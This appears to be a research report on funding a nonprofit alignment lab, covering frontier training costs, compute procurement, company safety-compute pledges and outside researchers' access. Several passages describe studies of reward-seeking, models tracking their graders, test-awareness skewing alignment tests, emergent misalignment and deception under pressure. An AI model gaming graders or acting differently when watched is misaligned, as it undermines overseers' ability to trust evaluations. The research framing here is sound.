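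Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. If it divides them evenly among ten tasks, the model gets 1,000 chances to learn each task's particular tricks. If it divides them among 1,000 tasks, the model gets only ten chances per task, but a general strategy can still improve over all 10,000 attempts. Useful general skills such as arithmetic benefit in the same way, so developers have good reasons to vary their training even if doing so also produces reward-seeking.

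A laboratory could test this prediction without a frontier model by training copies of an open model with the same compute but different numbers of tasks, then measuring reward-seeking in each. By repeating the experiment at several model sizes, it could forecast the result for frontier models, and a company could check that forecast against its own checkpoints. The theory also suggests a link with Tice's work. If training on text about well-behaved AI lowers p₀, reward-seeking would take more varied training to emerge, but enough variety could still produce it.

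### Predicting whether a finding will carry over

Before anyone pays to train a larger model, researchers can estimate whether a result will hold in it, partly by considering what ability the behaviour requires. Emergent misalignment requires only that a model learn from examples, which very small models can do. Reward-seeking requires a model to understand that something is grading it and to guess what that grader wants. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to become more common as models grow more aware of their situation. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results. If a danger depends on such an ability, researchers learn very little about frontier models by not finding it in a model that lacks the ability.

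A trend across model sizes is more informative than a single result. Suppose a remedy reduces bad choices by 30 percentage points in a model with 1 billion weights, 27 points at 3 billion and 24 points at 10 billion. The benefit falls by about three points each time the size triples, so researchers should expect about 21 points at 30 billion. If they train that model and find 21, they can predict with some confidence a benefit of about 11 points at a trillion weights. If they find only five, something has changed that was not visible in the smaller models. Even a good trend may break when a new ability appears, so the trillion-weight prediction would still need checking at the frontier.

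A model's activations may give earlier warning of misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Researchers with access to a frontier model's weights could try to make the same prediction for that model without first making it misbehave.

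Misalignment may also be predictable from the training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used forecasts of misalignment to decide which data to remove before training. On a multiple-choice test, this filter led to the least misalignment in all four models trained, though a simpler filter did equally well on one of them.

A remedy may also look weaker on a newer model because that model has less room for improvement. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at traits such as truthfulness, improved behaviour widely, but it did not publish the details of its training data. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own scenarios and reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion weights, in only 100 training steps of 512 answers each. Two other open models improved much less. The researchers suspect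 that their artificial data was not good enough for newer models, which also had less room for improvement.

Chance can also look like an effect of scale. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a model with 2 billion weights 60 times and let it choose its own rewards. Half the runs used a different wording of the request for a reward, but every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. All 60 still ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed to have feelings, and one wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. Self-reward probably produces more variety than normal training, but the project shows why a surprising result from a single frontier run is hard to interpret and why cheap, repeatable experiments are valuable.

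Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* says that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". The organisation has therefore made studying how training trends shape behaviour its first priority, ahead of testing current models. A laboratory with its own frontier model would still face this difficulty with the next generation.

### How many questions need a frontier run

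The table sorts eight questions from these studies by what it took to study them and what it would take to answer them for frontier models.

| Research question | Smallest scale among these studies | Who could have done it | What would settle it at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does narrow bad training cause broad misbehaviour? | Half a billion weights | A student | Permission to fine-tune a company's model |
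| Can training data reveal misalignment in advance? | 9 billion weights or fewer | A university group | A company's training data and permission to fine-tune |
| Does training on good traits improve behaviour widely? | 20 billion weights | Two people renting a training service | Permission to fine-tune a company's model |
| Can a smaller model learn to audit larger ones? | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic, or outsiders using an open model | The ability to send text to the model under audit |
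| Does reinforcement learning increase reward-seeking? | Olmo 3 (no effect found) | Anyone for Olmo 3, only OpenAI and its partners for o3 | Company checkpoints |
| Do models track their graders without writing about it? | Claude models | Anthropic | Company weights and training records |
| Does reading about AI in pretraining shape behaviour? | 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch | A small nonprofit | Frontier runs with different pretraining data |
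| Does more varied training favour reward-seeking? | Equations and simulations | One researcher with a laptop | Frontier runs with different numbers of tasks |

Two of the eight questions require changing a frontier training run. Some form of access to existing models would settle the other six, though two of those require checkpoints, weights or training records, which ordinary customers never see. On this evidence, better access to existing models would answer more questions than a new frontier model would.

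The true share of alignment research that needs frontier training is probably higher than its share of published studies, because studies that nobody could afford do not appear in the literature. Suppose that 30 of 100 important questions need a frontier run, and that researchers publish on a tenth of those 30 but on half of the other 70. The literature would then contain three frontier studies and 35 others, so frontier questions would make up 8% of published work instead of 30%. Companies can run frontier experiments but may keep the results private, which would make the published sample even less representative.

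Researchers may also be biased in the other direction, assuming that a question needs a frontier model because nobody has looked for a cheaper way to study it. Tice and colleagues, for example, showed that much of a pretraining remedy's benefit could come from the last tenth of training. Allowing for both biases, a reasonable guess is that between a fifth and a third of important questions need a modified frontier training run, although nobody has counted them systematically. A majority would need one only if many dangers showed no sign in smaller models, and the only hint of that here is the failed attempt to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3.

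A company could make some of these changes to a run it had already planned. Adding 1% of artificial documents to the pretraining data would cost little, but learning what they did would require a second run without them. Researchers could reduce the cost by starting both runs from the same checkpoint near the end of pretraining. Both versions would still need full post-training, perhaps more than once to rule out chance, so this would save less than it once did if Lambert is right that post-training now takes far more of the leading companies' compute than pretraining. A nonprofit that could afford only one frontier run could study the resulting model in depth, but it could not run a controlled test of a remedy at that scale.

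## What it costs to train and keep training at the frontier

Renting the chips to pretrain one model near today's frontier would cost roughly $350 million. Experiments, post-training and staff would raise the model's total cost to about $4 billion, and the cost of staying at the frontier would then roughly triple every year.

### The price of one run

The cost of pretraining depends on the size of the model, the amount of text, the speed of the chips and their rental price. For each token, the model needs one multiplication and one addition per weight to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations, which gives the rule of thumb of six:

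FLOP = 6 × weights used for each token × number of tokens

cost = FLOP ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

A model that uses one trillion weights for each token and trains on 83 trillion tokens needs about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly four times as much as the example at the start. A recent NVIDIA chip can do about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second at peak, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so this estimate uses a speed of 1.6 × 10¹⁵. At that speed, the run takes about 87 million chip-hours, which cost $350 million at $4 an hour. A cluster of 36,000 chips would finish in 100 days. The 10,000 chips that the ATOM Project recommends would take a year.

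Older chips would make the same run much more expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, apply this formula to the H800, an NVIDIA chip with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If pretraining achieves 15–35% of that speed and a chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour, as they assume, the example would cost between $600 million and $2.8 billion. The hourly price is also uncertain. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that compute prices may have been rising in 2026. At $6 an hour, the example would cost $520 million on its original chips.

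The $350 million figure is in line with outside estimates. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive known training run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. His figures count only energy and depreciation on hardware that companies mostly own. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that estimates based on cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as estimates of this kind. A nonprofit that rented at market rates might therefore pay about twice what a company that owns its hardware pays for the same run.

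Estimates of how fast training costs are growing range from about 2 to 3.5 times a year. The 2024 study found growth of 2.4 times a year, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5 times. The newer figure is consistent with Epoch's other estimates that training compute grows fivefold each year and chip performance per dollar grows 49%, which together imply that costs rise about 3.4 times a year. But Poleg's chart shows only a tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling each year. Companies publish little about their latest runs, so his chart may be missing the most expensive ones.

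Donors cannot sell most of their shares until 2027, so a laboratory would have to budget for a later and more expensive run. A $350 million run would cost $700 million a year later at the slower growth rate and $1.2 billion at the faster one.

### Why the final run is a small part of the bill

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs behind models it released. The rest went on scaling experiments, synthetic training data, basic research, models that were never released, and what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", which test a training recipe before the company uses it at full scale. The final runs' share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

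Newcomers might need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders by reading published methods, studying how the best models behave, or knowing that something is possible. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax may also have saved money in a way that a charity could hardly copy. Anthropic accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on.

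Epoch AI has broken down total spending at three companies. Its figures for Anthropic rely on projections that leaked to the press in late 2025.

| | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (January–September 2025) | Z.ai (January–June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research and training compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
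| Running models for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |

Reinforcement learning costs more per operation than pretraining because the model writes out each attempt one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle. Denain and Wu assume that it achieves only 5–20% of a chip's peak speed. At 10%, each operation would cost about 3.6 times as much as in the pretraining example. Companies also do far more reinforcement learning than they used to. Lambert estimates that the leading companies use 55% of their compute for post-training and 7% for pretraining. If that ratio held for a single model, $350 million of pretraining would go with about $2.75 billion of post-training. But his figures cover everything the companies do, including experiments, so a single final post-training run should cost much less.

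Data may be the most important ingredient that money can improve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that careful filtering may help large models less, and that better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible. A nonprofit could download the public datasets for free, but it would have to make or buy its own versions of the artificial data and practice tasks that companies keep private.

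A laboratory without customers would avoid most of the cost of serving a model, but it would still have to pay to run models for its own research, and that expense is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use was recently doubling about every month.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of a nonprofit's first frontier model. If the final post-training run costs as much as pretraining, the two together cost $700 million. If final runs make up 20% of research compute, close to MiniMax's share, the laboratory needs $3.5 billion of compute. Employing 500 staff at $1 million each raises the total to $4 billion. If the laboratory had to experiment as much as OpenAI did in 2024, it would need about $7.5 billion. The lower estimate is plausible because Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025,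 but Anthropic had several years of experience and the frontier has since advanced.

### What researchers could earn elsewhere

The assumed $1 million per employee covers salary, benefits and office costs, and is well below what leading companies pay when stock is included. The Chinese financial site 金融界, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock pay reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (*OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026).

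Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put OpenAI's revenue per employee at about $6.5 million in May, which, given the company's revenue, implies a staff of roughly 4,000. Even if OpenAI had grown to 5,000 employees by the third quarter, its stock pay would have averaged about $2 million per person a year, on top of salaries. Senior researchers probably receive much more than the average.

A nonprofit has no shares to offer, and a US tax on very high nonprofit salaries makes it more expensive to offer cash instead. It also could not expect to outbid Anthropic, which earned about $14 million per employee. It would have to recruit people who care enough about the work to accept less, or who are already wealthy from company shares.

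Higher pay would raise costs proportionally most for the cheapest designs. A laboratory that works on companies' models might have 100 staff at $1 million each and spend another $100 million a year on compute and model use. Matching OpenAI's average stock pay would double its budget from $200 million to $400 million. The same raise for 500 people at a frontier laboratory would add $1 billion to a $4 billion budget, an increase of 25%.

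### Reaching the frontier and staying there

A gift of $5 billion might be enough to reach the frontier once, but the model would not stay there long. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, so anyone could probably download something as capable within half a year. The nonprofit's model would still have a complete training record, which researchers could use for years, but they could not use it to find dangers that appear only in later models.

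To stay at the frontier, the laboratory would have to keep pace with companies whose budgets are growing very quickly. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. It also reports testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. One of Anthropic's contracts, for capacity in SpaceX's data centres, costs $1.25 billion a month, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Reportedly Paying SpaceX $15 Billion Per Year to Keep Claude Alive*, so a $10 billion gift would cover eight months of that contract.

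OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It spent about $20.9 billion in those three months, excluding stock pay. The largest gift considered here would not cover that quarter's loss. Much of the spending went to serving customers, which a nonprofit would not need to do, but the companies also use revenue from customers to pay for research. Anthropic lost only $567 million on revenue of almost $17 billion, so its customers covered about 97% of its costs.

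Companies can also borrow against expected revenue. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres, and lenders agreed to much of it before the company's revenue jumped in 2026. A laboratory that sold nothing would have little to offer lenders except its endowment.

Each year, a nonprofit may need more of other things as well as more money. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss is the average prediction error described earlier, here on OpenAI code that the models had not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain of METR, 2026) found that it fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times faster. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model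 gives to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

The new pace of progress may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI spent two years unable to make its pretraining runs larger, then solved the problem and applied the research it had saved up all at once. If so, progress should slow when the backlog runs out. A nonprofit would have more reason to worry if AI is speeding up research inside the companies, because the nonprofit would be competing against researchers with better tools than it could buy.

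Matching the companies' loss would not be enough to match their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's falling loss curve and pointed out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan was replying to Pachocki's proposal that each company stop at agreed limits, based partly on loss, until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. If companies kept to such limits, staying near the frontier would be much cheaper for a nonprofit.

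### Trailing by a year

Matching the previous year's frontier would cost a laboratory far less, because chips and methods improve in the meantime. Chips gain 49% in performance per dollar each year. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to a gain of about 44 times over six years, or roughly 1.9 times a year. Together these would cut the cost of repeating a $350 million run to about $125 million a year later. By then, at Epoch AI's growth rate, a new frontier run would cost $1.2 billion, about ten times as much. The true saving could be smaller, since Patel and Han tested only small models and companies keep many of their newest methods secret.

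But the follower's costs would grow as fast as the leaders'. If costs triple every year, a lab that starts out spending a tenth as much as the leaders would, in about two years, be spending roughly what the leaders spent at the start.

A model a year behind would also be weaker than the best open-weight models, which are free to download. The laboratory would be paying for the training record and the freedom to change the training run, so it might do better to choose a model size that suits its experiments and accept falling further behind the frontier.

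### How long a gift would last

The table assumes that the laboratory sells donated shares immediately and that its savings earn only enough to match inflation. Each staff member costs $1 million a year. For a laboratory that trains its own models and keeps pace with the frontier, compute costs triple every year. The other laboratories' budgets stay the same from year to year. The last row uses the same assumptions as the row above it, except that the laboratory kept its whole endowment in AI shares, which lost 80% of their value before it spent any.

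| Design | First-year cost | $1 billion lasts | $5 billion lasts | $10 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains its own models at the frontier | $4 billion (500 staff, $3.5 billion of compute) | 3 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Trains its own models a year behind | $500 million (150 staff, $350 million of compute) | 17 months | 3 years | 3½ years |
| Builds on open models | $500 million (150 staff, 10,000 chips at $4 an hour) | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
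| Works on companies' models | $200 million (100 staff, $100 million of compute and model use) | 5 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| Works on companies' models, after an 80% fall in AI shares | $200 million | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |

The $1 billion gift would run out before a frontier laboratory had finished a model. Raising the gift from $5 billion to $10 billion would fund only about five more months, because the second year costs almost three times as much as the first. No plausible change to the starting cost makes much difference. If the laboratory could produce frontier models for half the assumed price, $10 billion would still last only about two years.

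The $500 million budgets are close to what companies below the frontier have spent. Based on their accounts, MiniMax was spending at an annual rate of about $420 million in 2025, and Z.ai at about $620 million. A laboratory with a fixed budget could also fund itself from investment income. An endowment of $4 billion earning 5% a year above inflation would support the work on companies' models indefinitely.

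### If AI shares crash

Austin Chen, a co-founder of the grantmaking platform Manifund, has asked what would happen to this money if AI shares crashed. Most holders cannot sell yet, so a crash could shrink their gifts before they make them. An 80% fall from the offer price would take Anthropic's shares from $83 to about $17, and the co-founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. The price can move quickly, as it did when it fell in the days after the listing.

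A crash would hit most of the field's likely donors together, so a laboratory that lost its endowment could not count on other donors to replace it. Some of its costs would probably fall. If chip rents halved, the laboratory that builds on open models would need about $325 million a year instead of $500 million. A $5 billion endowment that had shrunk to $1 billion would then last three years instead of two. Researchers might also be easier to hire once company shares were worth less.

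One reason to keep some of the shares is that they would probably be worth most if AI advanced quickly, when safety research would be most urgent and frontier compute most expensive. But a laboratory would still owe salaries and chip payments if the share price fell. It could sell enough shares at the start to cover the costs it has already committed to, and keep only the rest. For the laboratory that works on companies' models, $1 billion in cash would secure five years of work whatever happened to the market.

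## How a nonprofit could obtain computing power

A nonprofit could get enough chips for a frontier-scale training run by renting them under a multi-year contract or buying its own. Hourly rental, donated credits and public supercomputers can provide enough computing power for experiments. An AI company could provide computing power for either purpose, but OpenAI broke the best-known promise to do so.

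The table gives prices for the B300, one of NVIDIA's newest chips. The sizes and waiting times are rough because suppliers publish few of them.

| Route | Typical size | Price per chip-hour | Wait | Commitment | If the donor withdraws | Enough for a frontier run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rental | Up to a few hundred chips | $9–11 | None, if chips are in stock | None | The laboratory stops renting | No |
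| Reserved contract | Hundreds to tens of thousands | About $5 | Several months | 1–5 years | It still owes the rent | Yes |
| Own cluster | 10,000 in the example below | About $2.70 | Perhaps a year or more | About four years | It keeps the chips but must pay to run them | Yes, slowly |
| Credits and donated chips | Tens to about 2,000 | Free | Set by the supplier | Often a year or less | Work ends when the credits do | No |
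| Public supercomputer | Up to about 4,000 | Free | Weeks to months | Usually up to a year | No direct effect | No |
| Share of a company's compute | No working example | Free | Unknown | Set by contract or law | No direct effect, but the company may stop | In principle |

### Renting

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks list prices at 75 providers. In early November the median hourly price was $9.32 for a B300 and $3.92 for an H100, an older NVIDIA chip. Another index put the B300 at $10.85 by the end of the month (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). The largest clouds often charge more. For a server with eight H100s, Amazon charged $55.04 an hour, or $6.88 per chip, and Google charged $88.49 (Laurent, *Cloud GPU Rental Prices*, 2026).

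Hourly rental requires no commitment, but the chips may not be available when the laboratory needs them. Only 10% of the B300 listings in Sarı's index were definitely available. Early in 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis asked providers for just 64 H100s or similar chips, and half had none left (*The Great GPU Shortage*). Interruptible rental costs about 46% less, but the provider can take the chips back at any time, so it suits only jobs that save their progress often.

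The median price of a reserved B300 is $5.02 an hour. At that price, the 87 million chip-hours needed to pretrain a frontier model would cost about $440 million, compared with $350 million at the $4 assumed earlier. A large buyer might negotiate a rate below list price. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that long contracts sometimes cost more than hourly rental, because some customers will pay extra to be sure of getting chips.

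Providers usually want a commitment of at least a year. SemiAnalysis reports that AI companies sign for four or five years and take 24,000 to 48,000 chips at a time, and that some now pay more than 20% in advance. In early 2026, buyers were waiting about three months for new capacity, and customers had already booked everything due to open before late summer.

A nonprofit with 24,000 chips could finish the pretraining run in about five months. Renting them for five years at $5.02 per chip per hour would cost $5.3 billion, with more than $1 billion due in advance if the provider asked for 20%. A frontier laboratory would spend a $10 billion gift in about 18 months and still owe three and a half years of rent.

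Providers like long contracts partly because they can borrow against them. They would probably ask a laboratory with no revenue for a larger advance payment or a claim on its endowment. Paying in advance is risky because the provider may fail. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that investors now want returns of 15–16% on newer bonds from CoreWeave, a large chip rental company.

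Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Their terms may forbid some experiments, such as tests of a model's hacking skills, so a laboratory should get written permission for these. The laboratory would also be storing its model weights on the provider's machines.

The market has loosened a little since the spring, though some figures show rents still rising. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic returned chips to SpaceX, which cut its rent for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. He expects new limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres to free more chips for American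 customers. But the Chinese financial site 中财网 reports in *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) that one index had the B200, a slightly older Blackwell chip, at $8.92 an hour in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier.

Some AI start-ups are trying to rent out servers they no longer need (The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). A nonprofit might take over one of these contracts for a shorter term than a provider would offer. It could also sublet its own servers if a donor withdrew, though this would be expensive. If it had reserved 10,000 chips for three years at $5.02 per chip-hour and lost its funding after the first year, it would still owe about $880 million. Subletting at half price would recover about $440 million.

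Laboratories that mainly use companies' models are better placed than those that rent chips. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of using AI models has fallen sharply in 2026 while chip rents have risen. He attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Buying 10,000 chips

NVIDIA sells B300 chips in racks of 72. IntuitionLabs reports price estimates from $3 million to $6.5 million per rack. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that each chip needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the equipment around it, so 10,000 chips would need about 21 megawatts. The other costs in this example are assumptions.

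| Item | Cost over four years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 139 racks | $660 million | $4.75 million each, the middle of the range |
| Network, storage and spare parts | $99 million | 15% of the price of the racks |
| Data centre lease | $150 million | $150 per kilowatt per month |
| Electricity | $58 million | 8 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| 25 extra staff | $100 million | $1 million each per year |
| Resale of the racks | −$132 million | 20% of the purchase price |
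| Total | $935 million | |

Four years of 10,000 chips comes to about 350 million chip-hours, so buying them costs $2.67 per chip-hour. Reserving the same chips for the whole period at $5.02 per chip-hour would cost $1.76 billion. Buying would save about $820 million however much the chips are used, because both the buyer and the renter pay for idle hours.

Utilisation matters if the laboratory can rent only the hours it needs. Buying then wins when

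utilisation > $935 million ÷ (rental price × 350 million hours).

The break-even point is 53% at $5.02 an hour and 29% at $9.32. At $5.02, it would fall to 40% with the cheapest racks and rise to 66% with the most expensive. If the laboratory could earn 5% a year by investing the money until it needed it, the break-even point would be about 58%. A laboratory that trains models continuously should exceed these levels, but one that runs occasional large experiments might not.

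The calculation depends most on future rents. If they averaged less than $2.67 an hour over the four years, buying would lose money even if every chip were always in use. Such a fall is plausible because, according to 中财网, a cloud company recovers the price of a B200 in about nine months at current rents, and profits that large encourage others to buy chips and rent them out. The site also warns that chip supply may outgrow the data centres able to house it. But forecasts of falling rents have been wrong before. According to SemiAnalysis, most of the industry expected H100 rents to drop as newer chips arrived, but the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026.

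A nonprofit that owns its chips can run any lawful experiment without a cloud company's permission. It would also suffer less if a donor withdrew, because it would already have paid for the chips. The lease, electricity and staff would still cost about $77 million a year, which it could cover by renting out part of the cluster. Ownership would be slow, though, because a building with 21 megawatts to spare may be hard to find, and 10,000 chips would then need a year to pretrain a frontier model.

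Few nonprofits have clusters near this size. Biohub, the biology research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, had about 1,000 H100s in 2025 and planned to reach 10,000 chips by 2028.

### Credits, donated chips and public machines

Cloud credits usually come in much smaller amounts. The Alignment Project's grants of up to £1 million include credits for cloud computing and companies' models, according to OpenGrants' *The Alignment Project*. At list prices, $1 million of credit would pay for about 12 B300s for a year, enough to fine-tune and study open models.

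Chipmakers sometimes donate large amounts of computing power, as NVIDIA did for Ai2's OMAI project. Another nonprofit, the Arc Institute, trained its Evo 2 biology model on more than 2,000 H100s through NVIDIA's cloud service. That seems to be the most any nonprofit has used for one model through a company's cloud, and it is a small fraction of a frontier cluster. A supplier that donates compute can decide how it is used and when the donation ends. If the supplier also builds AI models, a laboratory that criticises those models could lose its access to chips. Donated compute also raises tax questions.

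A nonprofit could apply for time on public supercomputers instead of relying on a company. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers free time on public machines and company clouds. The UK and the EU run similar schemes. Applicants describe a project and, if reviewers approve it, receive a fixed number of hours. The agencies usually restrict who can apply and expect the results to be public, so a laboratory could not use this computing time for work it had to keep secret. The laboratory would keep its allocation if a private donor withdrew, but it might lose it if government policy changed.

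Public supercomputers are too small, or too widely shared, to train a frontier model. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, each about as fast as an H100. If a laboratory had the entire machine and used it efficiently, pretraining a frontier model would take about eight years. On Germany's JUPITER, which has about 24,000 chips of the same kind, it would take nearly two years. Apertus, which was trained using 4,096 chips on a Swiss supercomputer, may have received the largest public allocation for an open language model. With a similar allocation, a nonprofit could train a strong research model from scratch and keep every checkpoint.

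### Promises from AI companies

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. People who spoke to Fortune (2024) said the team never received anything close to that. OpenAI had not told the team whether the promise meant 5% a year, 20% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024).

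Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that the 20% was for safety work across the whole company. On that reading, OpenAI could count work it would have done anyway. The promise also covered only compute secured by July 2023, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company added more. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, the full 20% would equal less than 1% of its total three years later. A nonprofit could avoid these problems with a contract for a stated number of chip-hours each quarter and a cash payment if the company failed to deliver them.

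A law could make the promise compulsory. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to prepare ways to "pace" automated AI research. *How to pace the US frontier*, a later proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies could do the safety research themselves or donate the compute to safety nonprofits.

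Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the proposal relies on publication. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would have to share what it learned with every competitor. But companies might then keep their newest code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the research less relevant. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code with an auditor's approval. It would start by requiring a minimum of about 5% of compute for safety, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it.

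Anthropic now spends roughly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so even the lower figure of 5% would be worth $2 billion a year. If it gave a tenth of that to outsiders, they would receive $200 million a year, as much as the whole budget assumed earlier for a laboratory that works on companies' models. But no such rule is in force. Gan points out that the White House accord that six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026 doesn't set an amount of compute for safety.

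### Who should give up the compute

A company that sets aside more compute for safety must take it from serving customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models which choice reduces the risk of catastrophe more for a given loss of service to customers.

The model begins when AI can fully automate programming and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. That takes 18 months at full speed, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The risk in any month is

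(h + k × speed of progress) × e⁻ˢ,

where h is the danger of having a model of the current ability for a month, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time S rises by about 0.7, the risk halves. More safety compute makes S grow faster, but with diminishing returns. Increasing safety's share from 5% to 14.8% speeds up learning by only about 36%.

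Taking compute from customers immediately reduces the service they receive but does not slow AI progress. Taking it from capability research does slow progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of ability. The slowdown also prolongs the danger at each level and makes customers wait longer for the finished AI.

The main result is that the better source depends on how much the finished AI would do for customers. Once capability research ends, its chips are free. If most of them can serve customers at once, delay is expensive, and customers should give up the compute. If few of them can, delay costs little, and capability research should give some up too. In the main example, customers have 35.2% of compute after paying for the extra safety work. Capability research is then the cheaper source if

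√(c ÷ 0.352) − 1 < 0.343,

where c is the customers' share after the AI is finished. This means that c must be below 63.5%. If all the freed chips can serve customers, c is 95% and customers should pay. If none can, c stays at 45% and research should.

The timing of the safety work also matters. Suppose customers give up 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months. Spreading the extra safety compute evenly cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Concentrating it near the start, when chips are fewer and models are less useful to customers, cuts the chance to 51%. OpenAI's pledge would have let the company leave most of the pledged compute until the last year.

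These percentages are not forecasts, since Gan took the 75% from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project and assumed that the danger ends when the AI is finished. The model covers one regulated company and represents its rivals only by a rule that no stage of progress may be delayed by more than 12 months. With a starting risk of 25%, the early safety work would cut the risk to 14%, and the answer about who should pay would be the same.

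Other assumptions can change whether the compute should come from research or from customers. Gan values service by its square root, so each extra chip is worth less to customers than the one before. If the value of extra chips falls faster than this, the 63.5% threshold rises above 100%, and the compute should always come from research. If it falls more slowly, the threshold drops below 45%, and the compute should always come from customers. It should also always come from research if research already uses more than 64% of compute. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it may, because at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on paying customers. However, the remaining 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be lower.

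The model also assumes that a regulator can see how a company divides its compute. Anthropic runs its chips as one pool and does not plan their use by individual task. Its estimate that safety received about 6% of research compute comes from approximate labels for a single week. If a company gave compute to an outside laboratory, the amount would be easier to check because the laboratory could count the hours it received.

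## What access frontier companies give outside researchers

Most outside researchers who study frontier models have only an ordinary customer account. A few have worked inside OpenAI or Anthropic with internal records, usually for a few weeks and on condition that the company may cut confidential material from their reports.

### Levels of access

The table runs from the commonest kind of access to the rarest.

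| Access | What researchers can do | A task it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid use | Send text and read the replies, with the company's filters on | Measure how often a model deceives a user who puts it under pressure |
| Use without safety filters | Get answers that the company normally blocks, and sometimes read the model's raw reasoning | Find out how much harm the model could do if someone broke its safeguards |
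| Fine-tuning | Train a private copy on new examples | Give two copies opposite beliefs about their grader and compare what they do |
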